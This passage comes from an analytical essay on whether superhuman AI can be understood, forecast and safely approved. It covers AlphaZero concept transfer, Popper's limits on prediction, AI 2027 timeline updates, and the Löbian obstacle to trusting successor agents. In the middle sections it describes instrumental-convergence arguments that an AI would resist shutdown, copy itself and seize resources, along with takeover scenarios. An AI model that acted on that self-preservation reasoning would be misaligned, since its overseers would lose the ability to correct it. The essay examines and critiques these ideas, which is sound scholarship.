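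Deutsch argues that human thought has made the jump too. He calls people "universal explainers" because they can create new explanations and criticize them, and he sees no limit to what they can explain this way. Another mind could surpass them in speed or memory, but they could make up the difference with machines. Deutsch rejects the idea that a superhuman mind could understand things that humans never could, even with unlimited help. He thinks it implies that part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

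The last step depends on the earlier ones. Something that humans can't explain might still have an explanation that another kind of mind can follow. Tax law, for example, is not supernatural just because goldfish can't understand it. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike goldfish, are universal explainers, but that is the claim in dispute.

The evidence that humans are universal is impressive but one-sided. Brains that evolved for life on the savannah have worked out what stars are made of, and nobody can name an explanation that is known to be true and that no human can understand. However, nobody could name one even if it existed, because any explanation we could name would be one that somebody had understood.

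The universality of computers does not settle the matter either. Someone who worked through Deep Blue's program on paper could arrive at the right move with no idea why it was good. Deutsch's claim is about creating explanations, a process that he says nobody yet understands well enough to program. His claim about people is therefore a conjecture, unlike the universality of computation, which is a theorem.

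Even if the conjecture is true, limits of time and memory could keep a great deal out of reach. Suppose an idea depends on how 20 considerations work together, and every combination has to be examined because any one may behave differently from the rest. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so at one minute each, a person who never slept would need two years. With 40 considerations, it would take about two million years. Paper helps with storage and computers help with speed, but somebody still has to take in the result. Anyone could in principle read all 17 million lines of the first machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At a line a second for eight hours a day, this would take about 590 days, and a reader who had checked every line might still not see why the theorem was true.

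When there is too much information to hold in mind, people usually cope by finding structure in it. A pianist reads four notes as one chord, and a mathematician cites a lemma instead of repeating its fifty-page proof. Whether a superhuman mind's ideas can be compressed enough for a person to understand depends on the ideas, so a general ability to explain things doesn't guarantee it.

Some winning sequences in chess have never been reduced to simpler ideas. With only a few pieces left on the board, a computer can start from every possible checkmate, work backwards, and label each position with the fastest forced win. Some of these wins take more than two hundred moves. Every move is perfect, but the kings and knights seem to wander, and nobody can say what any of the moves is for. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through several of these wins in *Stiller's Monsters*, reported that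 a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned the game the day before.

The program that produced this is simple and not at all intelligent, though the result looks like what Vinge had in mind. The program contains no explanation of the moves that is beyond human understanding. There may be no explanation shorter than the calculation, in which case a superhuman mind would also have to look the moves up. Or there may be a short explanation that only a better mind would find. Vinge's strong claim requires cases of the second kind, and we can't tell from the endgames which kind they are.

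### The air conditioner's plans

Cognitive uncontainability, as Arbital uses the term, depends on the domain as well as the agent. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play. The same program is easy to contain cognitively in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the pieces over.

A domain can be wider than it looks. According to Arbital's entry, a tic-tac-toe program is containable only if it cannot use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent in the face. A program that could do this would never have been limited to the nine squares.

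People may fail to imagine what an agent might do. Under strong uncontainability, they would also fail to recognize the winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand, because it depends on facts they don't know. For example, an 11th-century householder who saw the design for an air conditioner wouldn't recognize it as a way to cool a house.

The householder would need to be told how the machine moves heat out of the house. Inside, a liquid evaporates in a coil and takes heat from the air. A pump then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot enough to give up its heat outdoors, where it turns back into liquid. He would already know half of this, since everyone has felt wet skin grow cold in the wind. Someone with a pump could teach him the rest in an afternoon. Yudkowsky deliberately excludes such lessons from his example, in which nobody explains the machine or switches it on.

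The two sides in the example therefore have the same kind of brain and differ only in the facts they know. A believer in strong uncontainability can argue that if a thousand years of learning opened such a gap between equal minds, a superhuman mind could open a wider one faster. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human would get through a thousand years of thought in about nine hours. A follower of Hanson can reply that the gap closes as soon as someone explains the missing facts.

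In 1998 Max More, another of the thirteen commentators, identified a weakness in the argument from speed. A very fast thinker would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The facts behind the air conditioner came from centuries of work with real gases, and no one could have deduced them all by thought alone. The gap could open much sooner in mathematics and software, where little waiting is needed.

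Many such surprises may remain, even though the householder knew nothing about atoms or energy and physicists today have well-tested laws for nearly everything that happens in a house. A sceptic could reasonably argue that those laws leave less room for surprise, but people can know the laws and miss what follows from them. A chess player who knows every rule can still mistake a winning sacrifice for a blunder. People also lack many of the facts in some large areas, such as how cells and human brains work.

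The cases differ in what stands in the way:

| Who faces what | Recognizes it when shown? | Understands it when someone explains? | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goldfish, an interview | No | No | No abstract thought |
| An 11th-century householder, an air conditioner | No | Probably | Missing facts |
| One engineer, a whole airliner | Yes | Part by part | Time and memory |
| A grandmaster, a 200-move endgame win | No | No one has an explanation | Perhaps no short reason exists |

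Nobody has found a human in the goldfish's position, unable to learn an explanation that another mind understands, no matter how much teaching they get. This is only weak evidence against the strong claim, because until around November 2026 humans had hardly any superhuman work to study outside board games. They would also have trouble recognizing such a case, because they couldn't tell an explanation that no human can follow from a long mistake.

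### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess programs have long played at a superhuman level. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. AlphaZero was a natural choice because it was not trained on human games.

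The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. To find one, they compared the positions on a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those on a line it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ is the list for a preferred position and z⁻ the list for a rejected one, they wanted a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that separates the two:

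$$v \cdot z^{+} > v \cdot z^{-}$$

A direction like this may capture something that any club player already knows or that nobody could use, so the researchers filtered the candidates twice. They kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns in human games did, which suggested that it was new to people. They also tried to teach it to an earlier, weaker version of the network. A concept counted as teachable if this student learned from example positions to choose the right moves in new ones, but most candidates failed.

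The grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 positions each, in three stages. In the first, they chose moves without help. In the second, they chose moves and then saw AlphaZero's choice and the lines it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts, again without help. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four grandmasters did better in the third stage than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

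The study had only four players and few positions. If the three stages were equally long, each had 12 to 16 positions, so one extra correct answer was worth 6 to 8 percentage points, and the smallest improvement may have been a single position. If nobody had learned anything and the last positions were as hard as the first, each player would still have had an even chance of improving, ignoring ties, and all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who solved the positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from getting used to puzzles in which the obvious move was usually wrong.

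Even if the players did learn, it is unclear how much they understood. The researchers showed them examples without stating the idea, which the researchers had only as a vector. A grandmaster could pick up a feel for AlphaZero's choices without being able to say what he had learned, much like Vinge's superhuman with excellent intuition, who decides well but can't fully explain why.

The filter for teachable concepts limits the result more than the small numbers do. It removed any idea that a weaker network couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never saw the kind of idea that bears on Vinge's strong claim. The experiment provides modest evidence that humans can understand some superhuman chess, as Hanson and Deutsch would have predicted, but it doesn't show how much of the rest they could understand.

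The pupils were also about as close to the teacher in chess skill as humans get. They had decades of chess experience and needed to learn only a little beyond what they already knew. Beginners shown the same positions would probably have learned very little, although they have the same kind of brain and could be ready to try after ten years of study.

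## What can be forecast about a world with superhuman minds in it?

Even people who could understand everything a superhuman mind did might be unable to foresee it, because its actions might depend on something nobody had discovered yet. The philosopher Karl Popper built a general argument on this point in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the idea that people can predict the course of history. In the 1957 preface, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he said he had shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can do so. His argument starts with three steps:

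1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

An article in Mises Wire points out that the second step is the key one. Popper thought it was convincing in itself, since people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated it with two people in the Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first answers by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel himself.

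Popper's argument resembles the copying argument about chess, because anyone who can predict a discovery in detail has already made it, just as anyone who can predict Deep Blue's move can play it. But the copying argument compares a weaker mind with a stronger one, while Popper's compares the same minds at two times. His limit has therefore existed for as long as people have been learning, and it would also apply to superhuman minds, which could not foresee their own discoveries. Moravec expected to find the change quite clear as he took part in it, but at every stage he still would not have known what came next.

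Superhuman minds would still make forecasting harder, because of Popper's first step. If discoveries came ten times as fast, the next ten years would bring as many as a hundred years would have otherwise, so a ten-year forecast would be about as unreliable as a hundred-year forecast is now. This is closer to Hanson's thickening fog, where forecasts gradually become less reliable, than to a wall past which forecasting is impossible.

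The argument also leaves a lot predictable. Popper accepted conditional forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen if a government fixes a price. His third step is stronger than the first two justify, since knowledge influences history without deciding all of it. People can predict that someone will make a discovery without knowing what it will be. The man in the Stone Age would not have had to invent anything to predict that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads.

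Such forecasts usually rely on trends, which last only while the conditions behind them do. Popper distinguished these "contingent trends" from "immutable laws", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts it. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

### The makers' values

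Bostrom's comment from the same year gave a practical reason to try to forecast past the horizon. If people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, they would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions now. He thought people could know some things about that world and made three predictions.

He first predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. There is enough energy to do this. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider sending a one-kilogram probe to each of the roughly ten billion galaxies within reach. Accelerating all the probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. But the prediction also assumes that the superintelligence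 would want to expand, presumably because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. The prediction fails if the superintelligence can achieve its goal without expanding, or if whoever is in charge agrees not to expand and can enforce the agreement.

Bostrom's second prediction was that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. This depends on competition, because an agent with no rivals can waste resources indefinitely. Bostrom suspected, however, that there might be only one agent.

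Bostrom called the third the "track hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, people will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to choose its values, and its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit them. To forecast the end state, one would list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each value sets a track that ends in a world containing as much as possible of what is valued. For example, a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches would do so, though Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine.

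A forecaster who accepted all this might still not know what the end state would look like, because it is hard to work out, for example, which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure. The greater weakness is the assumption that the makers will succeed in giving the machine their values. Bostrom thought that only a serious mistake would prevent this. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) are much less confident in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. A company can write down principles and train an AI to follow them, but it "can't check to see whether or not it worked". If the makers can't tell which values the AI has, an outside forecaster who knows only what they intended can't tell which track the world is on.

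### What physics rules out

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, wanted to know what superhuman machines could not do. He objected to the common argument that such machines will do anything the laws of physics allow, so further speculation is pointless. Even if the premise is true, he replied, people don't know very well what those laws allow, and they can learn more without building anything.

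His best example was a result from 1982, when two groups of physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. The proof is short. The overlap between two states is a number s, which is 0 if they are completely distinct and 1 if they are identical. No process in an isolated system can change it. But two copies of one state and two copies of the other have an overlap of s × s, so a machine that copied both states would need

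$$s = s^2$$

which is true only if s is 0 or 1. The machine must therefore fail for any two states that overlap partly. The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, yet it limits what any mind, however intelligent, can build.

Exclusions like this avoid Popper's problem, because people can rule out an invention without knowing how anyone would try to make it. Some also set numerical limits. If nothing can travel faster than light, a superintelligence on Earth must wait at least 8.4 years for an answer to a question it sends to the nearest star beyond the Sun, which is 4.2 light years away.

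These forecasts depend on the physics being right. A superhuman physicist might find an exception, though that seems unlikely for laws tested so thoroughly. A more serious drawback is that the exclusions leave a vast range of futures open. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

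### Different goals, the same means

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. Forecasters can rely on its designers' intentions, as in the track hypothesis. If it is a copy of a human mind, they can expect it to inherit human motives. If they know neither its design nor its origin, they can still ask what would be useful to an agent with almost any goal.

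Steve Omohundro had taken the third approach in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He warned that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources at other people's expense, unless its designers took special care. None of this requires malice, because a robot that is switched off wins no games and one with more computers wins more of them. Bostrom's list of such means has five items: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The argument for instrumental convergence runs as follows:

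1. The agent has a goal, and how well it does depends on what happens in the future.
2. For most goals of this kind, the agent will do better if it survives, keeps its goal and has more ability and resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognize this and act on it.
4. So such an agent will probably pursue these means, whatever its goal is.

The second step carries the prediction, and a simple model shows why people find it plausible. Suppose an agent must choose between one path that leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off, and another that lets it choose later among n other outcomes. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the n + 1 outcomes, it will take the open path with probability

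$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 75 percent when n is 3 and 99 percent when n is 99. A forecaster can therefore be nearly sure which path the agent will take without knowing what it wants.

The argument from this model could fail in two ways. First, its probabilities depend on how the forecaster counts outcomes, since treating all 99 as one would reduce the probability to 50 percent. Second, nobody gives an AI its goals by drawing them at random. If its makers successfully trained it to accept being switched off, the number of other outcomes wouldn't matter. J. Dmitri Gallow got mixed results from a more careful version of this approach in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Even when he assumed random desires, he found that rational agents would tend to preserve their desires, keep their options open and leave less to chance. He found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list,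 including acquiring resources.

Acquiring resources also takes time and effort. An agent whose only goal is to finish a calculation by noon tomorrow might want another computer, but it has no use for another galaxy and little reason to start a war. Agents that want a lot may not want what humans need. Nielsen pointed out that either people or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines dominance, and he thought superhuman machines might similarly occupy a niche that humans barely use. But the machines might not stay in that niche, and they could harm humans even without competing with them, as people have wiped out many species they were not competing with.

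Bostrom did not think instrumental convergence would let anyone predict particular actions. A superintelligence might pursue an expected aim by a method nobody has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. His forecast has the same form as the one about Kasparov, but it is weaker because the rules of chess tell us what Kasparov is trying to do, while we can infer only intermediate goals from instrumental convergence.

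### An economy of copied people

Hanson tried the approach based on human motives in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI another way. Hanson calls such a model an "em", short for "emulation". An em thinks and feels as the original person did, but its owner can copy it in moments and run it much faster than a brain.

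He then applied standard economics. Suppose an em costs a dollar an hour in hardware and electricity and does work worth 20 dollars. Anyone can make 19 dollars an hour by running another copy, so people keep adding copies until the wage falls to nearly one dollar. Employers would copy the best workers, so most ems would be copies of a few hundred people. An economy that makes its workers in factories can grow as fast as the factories do, so Hanson expected output to double every month or so, which would multiply it about 4,000 times in a year. He thought the era might last only a year or two by the calendar, though it would feel like thousands of years to the fastest ems. He did not claim to know what would follow.

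Hanson's forecast works because ems are people, so he could draw on what psychologists and economists know about work, status and friendship. That knowledge would not apply to a different kind of mind. In Vinge's terms, Hanson described weak superhumanity, with minds that are faster and more numerous but not deeper. His forecast therefore stops short of the horizon that Vinge cared most about.

Hanson's central premise has not come true, since the leading AI systems of December 2026 are neural networks trained on data, not scanned brains. Much of his detail about em society therefore has no obvious application. His argument about wages still applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, however its mind was made, unless the law or the owners limit the number of copies.

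### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky returned to forecasting in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Once people can see that the laws of physics permit something useful, it is an easy call that someone will eventually build it, as happened with aircraft and Moon rockets, but predicting when is a hard call. They argue that it is likewise an easy call that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, but they don't claim to know how or when. The middle of the book tells a story about an escaped AI called Sable as one possible route among many.

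They support this with chess, where a player can be sure of losing to a strong engine without knowing how. But the chess forecast rests on a long record of results and on rules that make the players opponents. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and no rule makes them opponents, so a forecast needs an argument that they would be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces strange goals that its designers didn't intend, and that an AI with such goals would take resources humans need to live. The second part is instrumental convergence, which has the weaknesses already described. If either part is wrong, the outcome is no longer easy to predict, even if the AI would win any fight.

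### Where the forecasters lose confidence

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes a single path in detail, with two endings. They wrote it one period at a time, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. They call predicting how superhuman AI would go "an impossible task" and compare it to predicting a third world war in 2027. They still thought it worth attempting, much as the American military rehearses a conflict over Taiwan, because concrete predictions raise overlooked questions and let others check later who was right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander advised readers to treat the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

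AI 2027 is less confident in its forecasts after the end of 2026. Up to then, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 it forecasts that AI will noticeably speed up AI research, and it describes such effects as "inherently much less predictable". In its scenario, AI goes in a single year from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Its authors thought this might happen up to about five times faster or slower, which would mean anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

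Their confidence therefore falls before any superhuman mind appears, because of a feedback loop rather than a smarter agent's actions. Kokotajlo had the same difficulty in 2021, when he meant to write predictions up to human-level AI and beyond. In a discussion of *AI 2027*, he recalled that he "chickened out" and published only as far as 2026.

The scenario's record so far is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to roughly 75 percent. Forecasts of the next milestones have moved considerably. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made few changes to their forecasts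 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident".

Three months later they revised their forecasts sharply. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. The surprisal was therefore at least 4.6 bits, slightly more than for an opening chess move picked at random.

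They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down. They define this as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods disagree about the first date by more than a year:

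| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much AI is said to speed up staff | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date moves back if the model must also match a smaller speedup in May. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Other forecasters' reactions varied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and many others remain sceptical.

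Nearly all of these numbers concern when superhuman minds will arrive. Forecasters say much less about what the minds would do, and most of what they say is conditional. Lifland and colleagues warn, for instance, that companies will put humanity in an extremely bad position if they let a superhuman researcher with the wrong goals improve itself.

### Preparing for problems in the right order

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people should work on now if they can't foresee most of what is coming. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that this requires research effort to grow about 600-fold in a decade, and they expect it to grow at least ten-million-fold once AI matches human researchers. The margin matters because laboratory work and drug trials can't speed up as much as thinking. They assume that abundant thinking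 can make up for slow experiments, because researchers can use it to choose better experiments and to advance fields such as mathematics that hardly need any.

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate how fast AI could make the world change by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet leader. They write that many of the century's challenges and new ideas were "not even close to foreseeable" in 1925, even for someone trying hard. They think new concepts are harder to predict than new machines, and they suspect that most of the coming technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. Karl Popper had similarly argued that we cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.

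MacAskill and Moorhouse's solution is to forecast the order of events instead of the details. If a problem will arise only after people have a superintelligence that shares their aims, they can leave most of the work to the superintelligence. Searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. MacAskill and Moorhouse would prepare now for problems that come earlier, such as new weapons or a small group using AI to seize power, and for those where the chance to act will soon disappear.

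Agreements to share power belong to the second group. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence and neither knows who will win. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning everything may prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share, and its rival may prefer a guaranteed 80 percent share to an 80 percent chance. The expected shares are the same, but both countries avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign such an agreement.

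This approach needs no knowledge of what a superhuman mind would think, but it can fail if developments come in a different order than expected. If nanotechnology arrives early, people who put off preparing for it won't be ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this by also recommending better decision-making in general, which would help with problems nobody has listed.

### Institutions that set the pace

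Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that a century of progress will fit into a few years. They agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. Their main example is medicine, where new drugs must go through years of clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes five years to discover and seven to test. Even if AI cuts discovery to a few days, the drug will take about seven years to arrive instead of twelve, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

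MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to this kind of objection that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. That is reasonable for technology as a whole, but slow testing can still delay a particular drug. Kapoor and his co-authors think this delay might be shortened, and they ask how regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

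Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, counts even electricity and the internet as normal. Their later explanation of the essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), begins by saying that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. But if institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted, forecasters can learn something about a world with superhuman minds from how long hospitals, courts and companies have taken to adopt earlier inventions.

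That holds only while superhuman minds need those institutions to cooperate. A drug company can't sell a medicine without approval, but an AI company can use its own models for research without asking a regulator first, and Lifland and his colleagues expect the acceleration there. The two forecasts are therefore partly compatible, since AI research could speed up greatly in 2027 while hospitals changed slowly.

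They disagree more directly about what the models can already do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, including original research. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. Kapoor's group plans to repeat the test regularly as the models improve.

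## How can anyone approve an agent whose actions they cannot foresee?

Deep Blue's programmers could approve it without foreseeing its moves because, as the reference entry *Vingean reflection* explains, they could tell from how it searched that it was trying to win. At each turn, Deep Blue looked at its possible moves, the opponent's replies and the replies to those, and scored the positions it reached. It then chose the move that led to the best score against the strongest replies. Anyone who understands this procedure knows that, whatever move Deep Blue plays, its search gave no other legal move a higher score. They can also catch some disastrous mistakes in advance. If a programmer had accidentally reversed the sign of the score, Deep Blue would have tried to lose, and a colleague could have seen this in the code without predicting any moves.

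This gave the programmers good reason to expect sensible play, but it didn't prove that Deep Blue would win. The scores only estimated its chances, and an earlier version that worked much the same way had lost to Kasparov in 1996.

### Approval without a list

An inspector can approve a tic-tac-toe program by checking everything it will do. Only 5,478 positions can arise in play, so the inspector can go through them one by one and look up the program's reply in each. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so the inspector needs a single statement that covers them all:

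$$\forall s\ \forall a:\ \text{the agent does } a \text{ in situation } s\ \Rightarrow\ a \text{ is safe in } s$$

The quantifier ∀ means "for every". The letter a stands for whatever the agent does, including actions nobody has thought of. To prove the statement, the inspector uses the agent's rule for choosing actions and doesn't need to know which ones it will choose.

Arbital derives a general requirement from Vinge's Principle. Someone approving a smarter successor can't know exactly what it will sense, what state it will be in or what it will do, so their reasoning may refer to these things only inside quantifiers. Reasoning about an agent under this restriction is called Vingean reflection.

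The same restriction applies when an agent thinks about its own future. Another version of *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for one more minute. The player wouldn't take the minute if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it can't know those thoughts in advance. If it could, it wouldn't need the minute. An agent is "reflectively stable" if it already thinks the way it wants to think.

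### Trusting an equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to make Vingean reflection precise for machines that build their own successors. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like repeating floor tiles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, made Vingean reflection one of its main problems. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it among four problems in designing highly reliable agents.

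In the simplest model, an agent takes an action only if its formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of proof, proves that the action meets the agent's goal. Nobody expects real machines to work entirely like this, but proofs are a well-understood way to reason about actions without listing them.

Suppose a computer called A₀ runs a greenhouse and has to keep the plants from freezing. Its owner offers to replace it with A₁, which has the same goal and the same system T but a much faster processor. Before A₀ can hand over control, it has to prove that whatever A₁ does will be safe for the plants. It might argue as follows:

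1. A₁ does something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever A₁ does is safe.

A₀ can establish the first line by reading A₁'s code. The second line looks harmless, since A₀ already acts on what T proves. But A₀ would have to prove that line inside T, and a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 stands in the way. Write □φ for "T proves φ". For any T that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem is

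$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where ⊢ means "proves". So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so, and the two together give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
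2. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining the two, it proves "if T proves S, then φ".
3. That statement is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
4. T can verify that it has proved S, and φ follows.

Now let φ be the claim that opening every vent in January is safe. If T could prove the second line of the greenhouse argument for this action, it would also prove φ. T can therefore prove the line for all actions only if it proves that every action is safe, which would make T useless for choosing between them. A₀ could prove the line for one action at a time by first proving that action safe, but that would mean going back to a list of actions.

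Despite this obstacle, everything T proves may be true, and A₁ may look after the plants perfectly. A₀ just can't use this route to prove that A₁ will, and it would have the same trouble approving an exact copy of itself.

### Trust that runs out

A₀ can get around Löb's theorem if its successor uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five replacements the greenhouse has a computer that uses T₀, and this computer can't approve another that uses T₀. An agent that started with T₁₀₀ and had to approve its own further thinking once a minute would reach T₀ in an hour and 40 minutes.

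The early replacements might do no visible harm, because a weaker logic doesn't make a computer slower and T₀ may be enough to run a greenhouse. But the chain of replacements has to end, even if the levels are numbered with infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Oddly, each more capable machine also has a weaker logic than the one before.

An agent could instead add an axiom to T stating that the resulting system is trustworthy. By Löb's theorem, that system would prove everything, including that 0 = 1, so the agent could approve anything. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* explains that the strongest remedies lead to inconsistency in this way, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

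Suppose the greenhouse computer has to water a plant once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that on Tuesday it will either water the plant or put it off, and that it will put it off only if it has proved that the plant will get water eventually. If it trusts the proofs it will make on Tuesday, it can conclude on Monday that the plant will get water either way, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way on Tuesday and every day after, so the plant never gets water.

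*Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of the open problems, describes two constructions that avoid both inconsistency and procrastination. The first is parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same system, and the system contains an unspecified whole number κ. If a successor proves that the plants will be safe for κ days, its predecessor may conclude only that they will be safe for κ − 1 days. The logic no longer weakens from one generation to the next, but the agent has to put a time limit on its goal instead of aiming to keep the plants safe forever. The second is the "consistency waterfall", an endless series of systems in which each can prove that the next is free of contradictions. The discussion adds that neither construction is regarded as a final solution, though nobody has explained very well what is still missing.

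### Probabilities instead of proofs

People trust their own future judgement without proving that it is sound, so the Löbian obstacle may only show that proof is too high a standard. The usual reply is that people don't rewrite their own brains. Suppose a machine changes itself a billion times and each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals. On average, about 1,000 of those changes would be ruinous. A 90 percent chance of avoiding them all would require a risk of about one in ten billion per change. Proofs are attractive because their risks don't add up this way, provided that the axioms are true and describe the machine correctly.

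*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and his colleagues takes advantage of this. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on mathematical statements. The algorithm sets the prices so that no program that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a pattern that such a program could detect, the program could make unlimited profits by betting on it, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern.

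This leads to a kind of self-trust. If the algorithm supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, then on that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of roughly 90 percent or more, without knowing what its later reasoning will be. It also becomes nearly certain that its axioms yield no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can compute. Neither belief requires the complete certainty that Löb's theorem forbids.

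These guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", because it has had little time to compute. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions, so an agent built on it would need a decision theory.

### Work on tiling since 2025

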